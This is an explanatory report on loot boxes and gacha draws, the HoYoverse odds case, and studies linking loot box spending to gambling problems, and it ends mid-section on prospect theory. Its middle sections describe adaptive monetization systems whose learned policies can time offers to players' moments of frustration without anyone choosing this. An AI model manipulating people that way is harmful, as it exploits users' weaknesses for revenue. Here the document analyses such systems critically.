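# Loot Boxes, AI-Optimized Monetization and Persuasion: Evidence of Harm, Tests and Regulation

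## What are loot boxes and adaptive monetization systems?

A loot box is a purchase inside a video game that gives the player a random item, such as a costume, a weapon or a new character. Players pay with money or with a currency bought with money. Some items are common and a few are very rare. *Loot Boxes* (Xiao, 2022) gives examples that look like treasure chests, packs of cards, prize wheels and toy dispensers, but the transaction is the same in each. Game scholars sometimes use the term for any random reward, including free ones, but regulators and players nearly always mean the paid kind.

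Gacha is the East Asian form of loot box, in which players pay for repeated random draws from a pool of characters or items. The name comes from *gachapon*, Japanese vending machines that drop a random toy in a capsule. Close and Lloyd, in *Lifting the Lid on Loot-Boxes*, date the first video-game version to the Japanese release of *MapleStory* in 2004. Nielsen and Grabarczyk (2018), in *Are Loot Boxes Gambling?*, trace the commercial idea to the picture cards in nineteenth-century cigarette packs. The more of these cards a customer owned, the less likely the next pack was to hold a missing one. If a set has 50 equally common cards and each pack holds one, a collector needs an average of about 225 packs to finish it, including 50 for the last card alone. Modern games deliberately make the best items rare, which increases the number of draws needed.

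### Why free games depend on later purchases

Loot boxes spread with free-to-play games, which cost nothing to start and make money from purchases or advertising inside the game. According to Close and Lloyd, developers in Southeast Asia faced heavy counterfeiting, so they gave their games away and sold items inside them. Western companies copied the model on Facebook in the late 2000s and then on phones. In 2010 Valve added crates to its shooter *Team Fortress 2*. Players received the crates for free but could open them only with a key, which Valve sold.

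Free games attract a very large audience, and each additional player costs the publisher little. But the publisher earns nothing from the download itself. All its income depends on whether players come back and whether they then buy something or watch advertisements. Many never do, and a small minority of heavy spenders supplies a large part of the money. Publishers therefore closely track what players do after the download, and software that can shift that behavior slightly is worth a lot to them.

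Full-price games also adopted loot boxes. Electronic Arts added random player packs to its *FIFA* football series in 2009. The company's *Star Wars Battlefront II* (2017) tied success in the game to random purchases, and the anger that followed made loot boxes a political issue.

### One purchase, from dollars to prize

*Genshin Impact*, a free role-playing game released in 2020, is a useful example because US authorities have described its shop publicly and in detail. Players collect heroes, and nearly all the strongest ones, rated five stars, come only from random draws that the game calls Wishes. The steps and prices below come from the US Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2025), filed against the game's publisher, which trades as HoYoverse.

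1. The player buys Genesis Crystals with real money, in bundles that run from 60 for $0.99 to 6,480 for $99.99.
2. The player exchanges Crystals for Primogems, one for one. Playing the game also yields Primogems, slowly.
3. The player exchanges 160 Primogems for one Wish token.
4. The player spends the token on a draw. A shooting star falls, its color gives away the rarity of the prize, a silhouette appears, and then the item.

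Crystals are a virtual currency that players buy with money and spend inside a game. Once a player has exchanged money for Crystals, the price of a draw is harder to see. A draw takes 160 Crystals, but none of the six bundle sizes in the complaint is a multiple of 160. A player who wants a single draw and buys the smallest bundle has to buy three, which costs $2.97 and leaves 20 Crystals that buy nothing. Primogems earned through play and Primogems bought in the shop are also combined in one balance, which makes it harder still to tell what a draw cost. The European Union's network of national consumer authorities advises sellers to avoid mismatched bundles and repeated currency exchanges in its non-binding guidelines, *The Consumer Protection Cooperation Network’s Key Principles on In-game Virtual Currencies* (2025).

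Twenty-two members of ICPEN, an international network of consumer protection agencies, examined 439 mobile and online games and found a virtual currency in 78% of them (ICPEN, 2025). Of those games, 36% appeared to sell bundles that did not match the prices of the usual items, and only 7% let players look up how much currency they had spent.

Whether any of this hides the price is disputed. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency that had referred the case, dissented from this part of it. In *Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), he worked out that a draw costs between $2.42 and $2.67 and likened the calculation to checking the price of different-sized jars of peanut butter. That is a fair point about the price of a *draw*, at least for adults, who can find it by dividing.

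The price of a *prize* is harder to work out because it also depends on the odds of winning. Ferguson rejected the charge that the currency system misrepresented what prizes cost, but agreed with the majority that HoYoverse had misled players about the odds. In a typical promotion, each draw had a 0.3% chance of yielding the advertised hero. Players who pressed a "Details" button saw 50%, which was the chance that a five-star prize, once won, would be the advertised one. They had to press a second button to see the real odds. If the odds were 0.3% on every draw, a player would need about 333 draws (1/0.003) on average, costing more than $800. Some games shorten the wait with what players call a pity rule, which raises the odds after a run of failures until a rare item arrives. The US Department of Justice said that getting a desired *Genshin Impact* hero usually takes dozens to low hundreds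 of draws. The FTC announced in January 2025 that HoYoverse had settled for $20 million, so the allegations never went to trial.

Nielsen and Grabarczyk explain that in an ordinary sale, the price helps the buyer judge what an item is worth. When the buyer pays for a random draw, the price is no longer a reliable guide, because two people who pay the same amount can get different items. Better labels, such as published odds, can reduce this uncertainty but not remove it.

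### Paid or free, sellable or not

Random rewards in games differ in whether the player pays real money for the draw and whether the player can turn the prize into money. Nielsen and Grabarczyk call a payment or prize "embedded" if it connects to the outside economy and "isolated" if it exists only within the game.

| | Prize can become money | Prize stays in the game |
|---|---|---|
| **Player pays** | Crates in *Counter-Strike: Global Offensive*; packs in *Magic: The Gathering Online* | Card packs in *Hearthstone*; boxes in *Overwatch* |
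| **Player does not pay** | Items in *Diablo 3*, while it had an auction house | Items from defeated monsters in *Diablo* |

Only the top row contains loot boxes in the usual sense. The top left cell comes closest to a lottery. For example, a crate in the shooter *PUBG* could cost as little as €1 and hold an item that sold for as much as €1,000. Much of the argument about whether loot boxes are legally gambling depends on the distinction between the two upper cells, which is less firm than it looks in the table. Electronic Arts forbade players to sell *FIFA* items for money but, as Xiao points out, players sold them anyway. Packs designed to fit the upper right cell therefore belonged in the upper left in practice.

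### How large is the market?

Chance-based mechanics such as loot boxes brought in $23 billion worldwide in 2025, according to research by the financial data company S&P reported in The Star's *Video games in Europe face new restrictions on age, ‘loot boxes’* (2026). The S&P figure covers only random purchases, whereas an industry group's figure of about $12 billion a year for Europe alone covers spending on all in-game content, including fixed-price items.

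For comparison, the research firm Newzoo put the whole games market at $201.6 billion in 2025, excluding advertising, as the newsletter gamedevreports reports in *Newzoo*. Random purchases would then make up roughly a ninth of what players spend. That share is approximate because the two firms count separately and may include different purchases. Estimates have differed widely before. Close and Lloyd cited a forecast of $50 billion for loot boxes by 2023, more than double what S&P found two years later.

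Surveys suggest that loot boxes are mainstream. The ICPEN survey found them in 46% of the games examined. In Britain, researchers working for the culture department (DCMS) surveyed nearly 2,500 children and found that 45% had spent money on loot boxes, according to the department's *Government steps up industry pressure on loot box protections* (2026). It is harder to establish whether the spending harms them, and whether loot boxes attract people who already have gambling problems or cause those problems.

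### A fixed design and a learned policy

A loot box's prizes are random, but the publisher sets one price and one table of odds for all players. An inspector can therefore check the odds once, and the result holds for everyone. For example, if the publisher states a flat 0.6% chance of a top prize, an inspector who opens 10,000 boxes should find about 60 such prizes. A count far outside the range of 45 to 75 would be strong evidence that the stated odds are false.

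The contents and odds of a loot box can vary. HoYoverse changes its featured heroes about every three weeks, and under a pity rule a player's odds depend on their past draws. Still, the same rule applies to every player and is short enough to write on one page.

An adaptive monetization system is software that learns from users' behavior which offer, price, timing, difficulty or message to give each user to raise spending or engagement. Its objective is the quantity it is set to maximize, such as revenue per user over the next month. Its policy is the rule it has learned for choosing an action for each user in each situation. The policy can be written as a function, *a* = π(*x*), where *x* is everything on record about the user at that moment and *a* is the action. Training adjusts π to raise the average value of the objective.

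An adaptive monetization system can respond differently to two players who fail the same level at the same time. For example, a player who has twice bought something after a defeat might see a $4.99 bundle available for ten minutes, while one who has never paid might get a free booster and a reminder the next morning. The system can do this without an employee having written either rule, and it might give both players something else a week later, after collecting more data.

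Opening 10,000 boxes on one test account shows the inspector how the policy treats only one *x*. The results are weak evidence of how it treats a fifteen-year-old, or someone who tends to spend at three in the morning, and they may not hold even for the same account next week. The policy may also have settled on much the same action for nearly everyone, in which case there is little to find, but the inspector cannot tell that from a single account either.

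Loot boxes and adaptive systems are easy to combine, because an adaptive system can decide who sees a loot box, when, and at what discount without changing its published odds. The data this requires is routinely collected. The US Department of Justice described how HoYoverse tracked each player's progress and purchases and passed records of engagement and spending to outside analytics and advertising firms. None of the five counts in that case concerned offers tailored to individual players, so the case is evidence only that such records exist.

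How such a system affects people depends heavily on whether its objective is spending, engagement or agreement with a message. Spending is the most direct objective and means money per user over some period. Engagement means the time users spend in the game or the number of days they return, which a publisher may want for advertising or later purchases. Agreement with a message means that users come to accept a claim or do what a text suggests, which the system might record as a click, a "yes" or a change in stated opinion. These objectives can conflict. Hard selling may raise this week's revenue but drive players away by next month, while a system built for engagement may hold back offers for weeks. None of the three measures whether users are better off or regret their purchases.

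### Telling persuasion from manipulation

All of these objectives reward influencing people, and much influence is harmless. Persuasion gives people something they can weigh, such as a reason, a true fact or a real discount, while manipulation deceives them or exploits a weakness in their judgment, such as a bias, a moment of distress or confusion about a price. An interface built to manipulate people is called a dark pattern. ICPEN uses the phrase "manipulative design techniques" for unfair practices that push players into behavior that benefits the developer and is often harmful to the players or "contrary to their intent". The CPC Network singles out the use of cognitive biases to make consumers spend more than they otherwise would.

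A workable test for manipulation is to imagine telling the user exactly how the technique works and why it reached them at that moment. The technique is manipulative if it would then stop working, or if the user would object to having been steered that way. A countdown to an invented deadline fails this test, and ICPEN found such false timers. A notice passes if it plainly tells the player that an item they have been looking at is now cheaper. ICPEN also found that 32% of games pressed players to buy a life or a booster right after a loss. Such a prompt might pass if every player gets it and it simply offers another try. It fails if the system timed it that way because the player's record shows poor resistance when frustrated, and the player would mind knowing that.

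The test needs its second half because a technique can still work on people who understand it. A player may know that the shooting star exists to build suspense and feel the suspense anyway. The answer therefore depends partly on the user's own considered view and will differ between people, so an investigator has to ask users or run an experiment. The test does not depend on intent. A learned policy can end up selling to people at their lowest moments simply because doing so raised sales, without anyone at the company choosing this or knowing about it.

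## Do loot boxes cause harm, or do people already at risk buy them?

People who spend more on loot boxes tend to report more gambling problems. Researchers have found this repeatedly in surveys since 2018. They disagree about the reason for the link, though few now dispute that it exists.

Loot boxes may teach players to enjoy paying for a chance at a reward, so that some move on to betting sites and casinos and develop gambling problems there. Researchers call this the gateway effect. Alternatively, people who already have gambling problems may buy loot boxes because random rewards appeal to them in any setting. Or a trait such as impulsivity may lead the same people to do both. Different explanations could be true of different players, and in some players loot boxes and gambling could each lead to more of the other.

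| Explanation | What comes first | If loot boxes disappeared from games |
|---|---|---|
| Loot boxes lead to gambling problems | Loot box spending | Fewer players would develop gambling problems |
| People with gambling problems buy loot boxes | Gambling problems | Problem gamblers would spend less in games but gamble as before |
| A shared trait drives both | Whichever is easier to get | Gambling would stay as it was |

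A shared trait, such as a strong taste for risk, is the hardest explanation to rule out. A 14-year-old can often buy a loot box but cannot legally enter a casino, so a child with that trait will usually encounter loot boxes years before gambling, even if loot boxes have no effect on what the child does later. Evidence that loot boxes came first therefore does little to rule out a shared trait, although it does count against the idea that people buy loot boxes because they already gamble.

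Researchers could separate the explanations by randomly assigning players to versions of a game with and without loot boxes. The two groups would start out with similar impulsiveness and gambling experience, so a later difference in gambling would come from the loot boxes. Without such an experiment, the most useful comparison is with players who buy items at a fixed price. Someone who is just careless with money will buy both kinds of item, so if only loot box spending predicts later gambling, carelessness with money is not the explanation.

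### How researchers measure problem gambling

Most loot box surveys use the Problem Gambling Severity Index (PGSI), a set of nine questions about the past 12 months, such as whether people have felt that they might have a problem with gambling. The answers add up to a score that indicates risk but is not a diagnosis. For loot boxes, researchers ask how much people spent or how compulsively they buy. Palmer, Brooks and Clark (2025) measured both in *A longitudinal replication study testing migration from video game loot boxes to gambling*, using the five-item Risky Loot Box Index for compulsive buying. The index includes the statement "Once I open a Loot Box, I often feel compelled to open another".

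The PGSI has a weakness here because many players consider loot boxes gambling, including 68% and 86% of participants in two early samples. A player who has never placed a bet might answer the gambling questions with loot boxes in mind. A correlation between loot box buying and gambling problems could then come from measuring the same behavior twice. Sidloski and colleagues raised this possibility in 2022, noting that 9% of participants in one dataset denied gambling in the past year but reported at least some gambling problems over the same year.

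Xiao, Newall and James (2023), in *To screen, or not to screen*, tested the idea by randomly splitting 2,027 survey participants into two halves. One half answered the PGSI in the usual way. The other half first saw a full list of gambling activities and an instruction not to count loot boxes, and only those who had recently gambled went on to the PGSI. Loot box spending correlated with problem gambling in both halves, so the confusion probably does not explain the link, but it did inflate the scores. Nearly all earlier surveys gave the PGSI to everyone, so they probably overstated how many loot box buyers have a gambling problem.

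In their commentary *Prediction of problem gambling by demographics, gaming behavior and psychological correlates*, Xiao, Ballou and Eben (2025) objected that core items in a survey of young gacha players in Hong Kong had been altered so much that they no longer measured problem gambling. Good evidence on gacha is also scarce. *Social communities in gacha gaming and adolescent problem gambling risk* (2026) points out that researchers have mostly grouped gacha with other loot boxes or studied only adults.

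### What a correlation of 0.26 means for one player

*Video game loot boxes are linked to problem gambling* (Zendle and Cairns, 2018) reported the first large survey, of 7,422 gamers. Loot box spending shared about 5.4% of its variation with the severity of gambling problems, compared with 0.4% for spending on other in-game purchases. Participants knew what the survey was about, so people with strong feelings about loot boxes may have been more likely to take part. Zendle and Cairns therefore repeated the work with 1,172 gamers who had not signed up for a loot box study. *Loot boxes are again linked to problem gambling* (2019) reported nearly the same result, 5.1%.

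Garea, Drummond and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-Analysis of the Relationship between Problem Gambling, Excessive Gaming and Loot Box Purchasing*, combined 15 studies with 16,229 participants and found an average correlation of r = 0.26 (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.38) between loot box spending and gambling symptoms. *Loot boxes, problem gambling, and problem video gaming* (Spicer, Nicklin and colleagues, 2022) found a positive link in 12 of 13 publications, with a mean correlation of r = 0.27. The reviews agree partly because they draw on many of the same early surveys, so they are not two independent confirmations.

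A correlation of 0 means that knowing one quantity doesn't help predict the other, and 1 means that the two rise together in a straight line. Squaring 0.26 gives 0.068, so spending and symptoms share about 7% of their variation. If, for simplicity, we assume that both follow a bell curve, a player who outspends 84 of every 100 players would have an expected symptom score higher than that of about 60 in 100, though the actual score could fall almost anywhere. Under the same assumption, about 13 in 100 of the top 5% of spenders would also be in the top 5% for gambling symptoms, compared with 5 in 100 if spending and symptoms were unrelated.

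Heavy spending is therefore a poor way to identify an individual problem gambler, since 87 of those 100 top spenders would not be among the worst affected. But a publisher with millions of players would find badly affected people two and a half times as often among its top spenders as among players chosen at random. The exact figures would differ in real data, which are more lopsided than a bell curve because most people report no gambling problems and a small minority of players does much of the spending. The worst affected would still be overrepresented among top spenders, though most top spenders would not be among them.

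The results behind this average also varied widely, and Garea and colleagues calculated that about 98% of the variation reflected real differences between studies, not chance. The surveys asked about spending in different ways and recruited different kinds of people, all in Western countries. Xiao, Newall and James describe a survey in mainland China that found no statistically significant link. Only 9.9% of its participants had gambled in the past year, compared with 40–60% in international studies, so the sample may have included too few gamblers to detect a link.

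### Is it the chance or the spending?

If a taste for random rewards connects loot boxes to gambling, spending on physical trading card packs should show the same link to problem gambling. Xiao, Zendle and colleagues (2025) tested this with 1,961 card game players in *Card pack and loot box spending are both positively correlated with problem gambling*. Problem gambling correlated with spending on loot boxes at r = 0.31, on physical packs at r = 0.15, and on virtual card packs, which are a kind of loot box, at r = 0.19. Randomness alone does not seem to determine how strong the link is. Either some designs do more harm than others or different designs attract different people, but a one-time survey cannot establish which.

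The 2026 paper *Internet Gaming Disorder, Problem Gambling Symptoms and Mental Health in Spanish Adolescents* fits the randomness explanation even less well. After statistical adjustment, adolescents who made in-game purchases had 74% more gambling symptoms than those who did not, while opening loot boxes showed no significant link with gambling symptoms. This null result is limited, though, because the study asked only whether adolescents had opened loot boxes, which can be free. Spicer and colleagues had already noted that the link with problem gambling is weakest for free boxes and stronger among players who sell what they win.

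A larger Canadian study points the other way. Petrova (2026), in *Buying video game loot boxes linked to higher rates of problem gambling*, reports that the psychologist Hyoun Kim and colleagues studied 3,709 adults who gambled at least monthly and played video games. More than half of the loot box buyers met the criteria for moderate-risk or problem gambling, compared with about a fifth of the others. The difference persisted after the team controlled for time and money spent on lotteries, sports betting, casino games and other gambling. Only electronic gambling machines were more strongly associated with gambling problems. Buyers' ordinary gambling habits therefore do not fully explain their problems, but the results would be the same if problem gamblers sought out every available form of chance.

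### Following players over time

Brooks and Clark (2022), in *The gamblers of the future*, recruited 415 young adults who did not gamble and 221 who did, and questioned them again six months later. Among the non-gamblers, those who had spent more on loot boxes were more likely to have started gambling, and they spent more on it. Spending on fixed-price items predicted neither, which suggests that the link reflects a liking for chance rather than carelessness with money.

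Palmer, Brooks and Clark then repeated the study in British Columbia on a much smaller scale. They recruited through Reddit and a university gaming server and received 317 completed surveys. They kept only 126 after removing those with failed attention checks, apparent bots and other faults. The remaining respondents were aged 19 to 25, and 83 of them said they did not currently gamble. Six months later, 54 of these 83 replied, and seven of them had begun to gamble.

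Seven cases are too few to show much. After adjustment for fixed-price purchases, each doubling of loot box spending was associated with 1.31 times the odds of starting to gamble. But the interval ran from 0.90 to 2.20, so the data are compatible with anything from a slight fall in the odds to slightly more than a doubling. The result for gambling spending was clearer. Each doubling of loot box spending was associated with about a third more gambling spending six months later, and fixed-price purchases had almost no association with gambling spending after adjustment for loot box spending.

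Palmer and colleagues also ran a Bayesian analysis, which starts from an existing estimate and updates it with new data. It found, with moderate support, that the odds of starting to gamble were 27% higher for each doubling of loot box spending. On that estimate, a player who spends $240 a year has roughly 2.6 times the odds of one who spends $15, since $240 is four doublings of $15. But the starting estimate came from Brooks and Clark's earlier data, and there were only seven new cases to update it. The result was therefore likely to agree with the first study, and is better treated as a pooled estimate than as an independent check.

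"Starting" to gamble also didn't have to mean gambling for the first time, since 35 of the 83 people who said they did not currently gamble had gambled before. The average gambling spend at follow-up is too high to have come from seven people, so some players who said they did not gamble must have reported spending money on it. The people who dropped out of the study had spent more on loot boxes (a median of $100, compared with $50), so the follow-up lost many of the players most relevant to the question.

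#### Two studies of adolescents

In *Loot box purchases and their relationship with internet gaming disorder*, González-Cabrera, Basterra-González and colleagues (2023) studied 2,213 pupils aged 11 to 17 at seven schools in the Spanish province of Valencia. About a quarter had bought loot boxes in the previous year. Six months later, the buyers were 2.28 times as likely as non-buyers to report gambling online (95% interval 1.80 to 2.89). The ratio was 1.96 for boys and 3.59 for girls.

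These figures look stronger than Palmer's, but the analysis was simpler. It split the pupils by sex but did not adjust for anything else, such as impulsivity or other in-game purchases. It also did not separate pupils who started gambling during the six months from those who already gambled at the first survey. Buyers were already 2.87 times as likely to gamble online at that first survey, so the ratio of 2.28 six months later could simply reflect the existing difference.

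The researchers also examined whether loot box buyers went on to develop online gambling disorder, making this one of the few studies to follow buyers through to a serious problem. Only 25 pupils met the criteria at the second survey. Buyers had four times the risk of non-buyers, with an interval from 1.5 to 10.4. For girls alone the ratio was nearly 11, but the interval ran from 2 to 49, and for boys there was no significant difference. The researchers advise caution with these numbers, and it would be unwise to base an argument about girls on them.

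In November 2025 a team from KU Leuven and Ghent University, led by Eva Grosemans, published a study that followed Belgian adolescents aged 10 to 17 for a year. According to the publisher's summary, *Teens who play video games with gambling-like elements more likely to start* (2025), 2,289 took the first survey, but only 561 took part in both rounds. The team used a cross-lagged model, which tests both directions at once. In simplified form, with *G* for gambling, *E* for contact with gambling-like elements, and 1 and 2 for the two surveys:

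*G*₂ = *a*·*G*₁ + *b*·*E*₁

*E*₂ = *c*·*E*₁ + *d*·*G*₁

The terms *a* and *c* measure how much people stay the same. The terms of interest are *b*, which measures whether contact with gambling-like elements predicts a change in gambling, and *d*, which measures whether gambling predicts a change in such contact. The team found a modest positive *b* and no significant *d*. Attitudes accounted for much of the effect, as adolescents with more contact came to view gambling more favorably and to intend to gamble.

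This is better evidence on direction than a single survey can give, because the model takes earlier gambling into account. It is weaker evidence about loot boxes specifically, because *E* also covered prize wheels, casino-style games without cash prizes and gambling videos, and a single instance in the past year counted as contact. The most common form of gambling was scratch cards, which about 37% had used. Using a scratch card is far from having a gambling problem. In comments published by Science Media Centre Spain in *Adolescents who play video games with loot boxes and other gambling-like elements* (2025), Hibai González of the University of Barcelona said the result supports the gateway effect and firm regulation, but noted that adolescents may misremember their gambling or adjust their answers to suit their peers. The model also does not rule out a shared trait as the explanation,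 since adolescents with a taste for risk may take up scratch cards faster as they grow older, with or without loot boxes.

#### Gamblers who come to loot boxes

There is also some evidence that people already at risk buy loot boxes. Among players who had not bought loot boxes, Brooks and Clark found that mistaken beliefs about gambling predicted later loot box spending, though they treated this as preliminary. Grosemans and colleagues found nothing similar in Belgium, perhaps because adolescents have had less time to form gambling habits to carry into games.

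Siste, King and colleagues (2025), in *Scrutinizing the Gateway Relationship Between Gaming and Gambling Disorder*, reviewed 289 publications, up to July 2024, on the overlap between gaming and gambling. Only 12 followed people over time. All five studies of adolescents supported a gateway effect. Of the four adult studies that tested for one, two found it and two did not. These counts should be read with caution because the exposures ranged from loot boxes to gambling advertisements and problem gaming. One of the two adult studies that found no effect, *No effect of short term exposure to gambling like reward systems* by D'Amico, Drummond and colleagues (2022), was an experiment rather than a follow-up study. It found that a brief session of play did not change risk-taking, which is evidence against an immediate effect but does not test whether a habit builds up over months.

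Players' own accounts support more than one explanation. Fullwood, Spicer and colleagues (2022), in *Loot boxes and problem gambling*, asked people who felt that loot boxes had led them to gambling, or gambling to loot boxes, to explain why. They most often mentioned sensation-seeking, getting used to gambling-like behavior, and the addictive nature of both. Getting used to gambling-like behavior is consistent with the gateway effect, while sensation-seeking sounds more like a trait they already had.

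Researchers have measured such traits, but mostly in one-time surveys. *Exploring the relationships between psychological variables and loot box engagement, part 1* reports on 1,495 loot box buyers and 1,223 players who bought only other game content. Risky loot box use was associated with impulsivity and with mistaken beliefs about gambling. In a companion paper, Spicer, Close and colleagues (2024) describe earlier results on impulsivity as equivocal. Siste and colleagues interpret that paper as showing that gambling beliefs explain the move from gaming to gambling better than loot boxes alone do. A useful study would measure impulsivity and gambling beliefs before players first buy a loot box, then test whether buying still predicts gambling among people with equal scores. The studies in British Columbia and Valencia did not adjust for impulsivity or gambling beliefs.

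### Excessive play, distress and debt

Garea and colleagues found that loot box spending correlated with excessive gaming about as strongly as with gambling symptoms (r = 0.25, from seven studies with 3,436 participants). Spicer and colleagues found a correlation of r = 0.40 in a similar number of people, largely because two big surveys with high correlations weighed heavily in their average. The true size of the link is very uncertain, because adding or reweighting one or two surveys can change the estimate that much.

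One study in their review found that, among German players of games that sell competitive advantages, problem gaming predicted whether someone bought loot boxes at all, while problem gambling predicted how often they bought them. Another, of *Fortnite* before its publisher removed loot boxes, found no significant link between loot box spending and gaming disorder. Social influences drove the spending. In Valencia, loot box buyers overall did not have a significantly higher risk of a gaming disorder six months later. Girls who bought them did, but the analysis was based on only 35 cases across both sexes.

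Results on distress depend on what researchers measure. Etchells, Morgan and Quintana (2022), in *Loot box spending is associated with problem gambling but not mental wellbeing*, found no link with wellbeing. Xiao, Zendle and colleagues reached a similar but firmer result in their survey of card players. They used an equivalence test, which checks whether an effect is small enough to ignore, and concluded that any link with distress or poor wellbeing was weaker than r = 0.1.

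Both studies looked at how much people spent, but $50 a month is usually a larger share of a student's income than an engineer's. *Loot box spending is associated with greater distress when normalized to disposable income* (2025) reanalyzed data from that line of research and found a link between distress and spending as a share of disposable income. The link is plausible, but dividing by income builds income into the measure. People with little money tend to be more distressed anyway, so part of the link could come from poverty rather than loot boxes. The survey of 1,495 buyers found more distress among those who bought compulsively, which again suggests that how people buy is more closely related to distress than how much they spend in total.

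Distress may also come before loot box buying. Mark Griffiths, a psychologist who studies gambling, says in Flinders University's *Warning about video game rewards* (2025) that depression and anxiety can precede gambling problems or follow from them. He suggests that the same may be true of loot boxes, though their link with distress is weaker. Both could happen to the same person, such as someone who buys loot boxes to cope with a bad month and then regrets the spending.

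Debt is the most obvious harm to expect from loot boxes, but it is one of the least studied. Palmer and colleagues argue that the harms of excessive loot box buying are mainly financial and resemble those of gambling, such as chasing losses and borrowing money. Kim's team found that loot box buyers reported more financial emergencies, strained relationships and trouble at work, but the team was measuring harms from the participants' gambling. The buyers were also more likely to have full-time jobs and upper-middle incomes, so the study provides little evidence of how loot boxes affect households that are short of money.

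### What surveys cannot settle

Nearly all of these figures depend on people remembering what they spent over six months or a year. Random memory errors usually make a correlation look weaker than it is, but other errors can make it look stronger. For example, a person who worries about gambling may keep a closer count of purchases, or may exaggerate both the worry and the spending. Publishers hold a record of each transaction, as the American case against HoYoverse showed. Linking those records to questionnaires, with the players' consent, would remove the reliance on remembered spending, which is one of the biggest weaknesses in the field.

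Many samples also consist of unusually keen players. In the research that Flinders University described, 96% of participants had bought a loot box in the past year, compared with about 25% of the Valencia pupils. Such samples can still show whether heavier buyers have more problems, but not how common those problems are among ordinary players.

The closest thing to a field experiment came when the publisher of *Heroes of the Storm* removed its loot boxes. Spicer and colleagues report that problem gamblers then spent significantly less. This suggests that loot boxes had led them to spend more, although the group was small and the results varied with the statistical model. The finding fits the idea that people with gambling problems buy loot boxes, but the study did not test whether loot boxes had caused those problems.

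To go further, a publisher could switch off loot boxes for a random half of new adult players and sell them the same items at fixed prices, and researchers could ask both halves about gambling a year later. In both young adult studies, 11–13% of non-gamblers took up gambling within six months, so the trial would need about 2,000 people in each group to reliably detect a rise from 12% to 15%. Palmer and colleagues had 54 in total. Assigning children to buy loot boxes would be unethical, but researchers could randomly offer help cutting back to children who already buy them and see whether those who cut back gamble less afterwards.

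*A Wise Intervention for Adolescents Who Purchase Loot Boxes (WISEBOx)* (González-Cabrera, Caba-Machado and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot program with 38 adolescents who had bought loot boxes. Fewer reported buying them at the one-month follow-up than in the year before the program. But the pilot had no comparison group, and fewer people will buy something in a short period than in a whole year even if nothing has changed. The paper presents the pilot as grounds for a controlled trial.

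### Does the British conclusion of 2022 still hold?

After a public call for evidence, the British government concluded in 2022 that buying loot boxes is associated with gambling problems and other harms, but that research had not established that one causes the other. This was a fair summary at the time, when almost all the studies were one-off surveys.

The government's conclusion is still accurate in late 2026, though a causal effect on *starting* to gamble now looks more likely than it did then. Brooks and Clark's follow-up appeared shortly after that conclusion, and the Belgian study later found movement from games to gambling but not back. There has been much less progress on gambling *problems*. Palmer and colleagues did not measure them at follow-up, and the Valencia study had only 25 cases.

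Garea and colleagues argue that the link between loot boxes and gambling problems is troubling whichever causes the other. Either loot boxes worsen gambling problems, or a disproportionate share of their revenue comes from people who already have such problems. Both possibilities are good reasons to protect people before we have proof, but the choice of protection depends on which is true. Keeping children away from loot boxes should prevent some later gambling problems if loot boxes start people gambling. If they mainly attract people who already gamble too much, a spending cap would help those people more than an age limit, which would miss most of them.

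## Why do paid random rewards raise spending, and who does the spending?

Researchers offer four main explanations of why people keep paying for random draws. Rewards that come at unpredictable moments keep people trying, near misses make them want another go, small chances feel larger than they are, and stopping seems to waste the money already spent. These explanations could all be true, but the evidence for them is uneven, and little of it comes from records of what players paid.

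### Unpredictable rewards and near misses

A reward follows a variable-ratio schedule if it arrives after an unpredictable number of tries. In B. F. Skinner's animal experiments in the mid-twentieth century, pigeons on such a schedule pecked fast and kept pecking long after the food stopped. Loot boxes follow a similar pattern, and a player can open the next one within seconds. *Heavy spenders in digital games* (Meschik, Hammer and colleagues, 2026) reports that gambling researchers consider the frequency of results one of the strongest predictors of addictive behavior. But pecking takes little effort, so the animal experiments are better evidence about persistence than about willingness to pay.

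A near miss is a loss that looks almost like a win, such as two of the three jackpot symbols on a scratch card. Loot boxes can produce the same feeling with a slow reveal. In *It's the Attraction of Winning That Draws You in*, an interview study of British players, one player described a football pack that seems about to reveal Ronaldo but then reveals a lesser player. In *The Candy Crush Sweet Tooth*, Larche, Musielak and Dixon (2016) monitored 60 keen *Candy Crush* players for half an hour and found that narrowly failing a level increased their frustration and urge to continue.

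The link between this urge and spending is less clear. In the scratch card experiment *Increased Urge to Gamble Following Near-Miss Outcomes May Drive Purchasing Behaviour*, the people with the strongest urges after a near miss bought more cards. Stange and Dixon (2020), in *Scratch Card Near-Miss Outcomes Increase the Urge to Gamble*, then ran a stricter test in which 138 people had to either cash out or stake all their winnings on another card. Near misses again raised the urge to gamble but did not lead to more buying.

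### What a 1% chance costs

Suppose an item drops with probability *p* = 0.01 on each $2 draw and the odds never change. If *N* is the number of draws a buyer needs, the chance of still having nothing after *n* draws is

P(*N* > *n*) = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The average number of draws is 1/*p* = 100, which costs $200. The median is 69 draws, or $138, because 69 is the smallest *n* for which 0.99ⁿ is at most one half. About one buyer in ten needs at least 230 draws (0.99²²⁹ ≈ 0.10) and pays at least $460.

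Now suppose the seller guarantees the item at draw *G* = 90. The average number of draws becomes

(1 − (1 − *p*)ᴳ) / *p* = (1 − 0.99⁹⁰) / 0.01 ≈ 59.5

and the share of buyers who reach the last draw is (1 − *p*)ᴳ⁻¹ = 0.99⁸⁹ ≈ 0.41.

| | 1% odds forever | 1% odds, guaranteed at draw 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost | $200 | $119 |
| Median cost | $138 | $138 |
| Highest possible cost | No limit | $180 |
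| Share of buyers paying $180 or more | 41% | 41% |

The guarantee makes no difference to the 59% who win earlier. The other 41% pay exactly $180, whereas without it they would have paid $378 on average. The saving also depends on the seller not raising the price. At $3.36 a draw, the average buyer's spending would return to $200, and the cap would rise to about $302.

In this example, money already spent is a good reason to continue only if there is a guarantee. With fixed odds, a player who has spent $160 without success is no closer to the item than at the start and will still need to spend another $200 on average. Continuing so as not to waste the $160 is the sunk cost fallacy. With the guarantee, the same player is at most ten draws from the item, will spend about $19 more on average, and would lose real progress by stopping. The guarantee therefore limits what the item can cost but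 also gives players who are close to it a good reason to keep paying. Meschik and colleagues cite earlier work that associates loot boxes with the sunk cost fallacy, but they did not test for it in their own survey.

### Why a seller would add a guarantee

Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced in 1979, describes how people judge risky choices. One of its claims is that people give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. Gan (2023), in *Gacha Game*, works out how a seller would exploit this, using a standard formula for the weight *w* that a buyer gives to a probability *p*:

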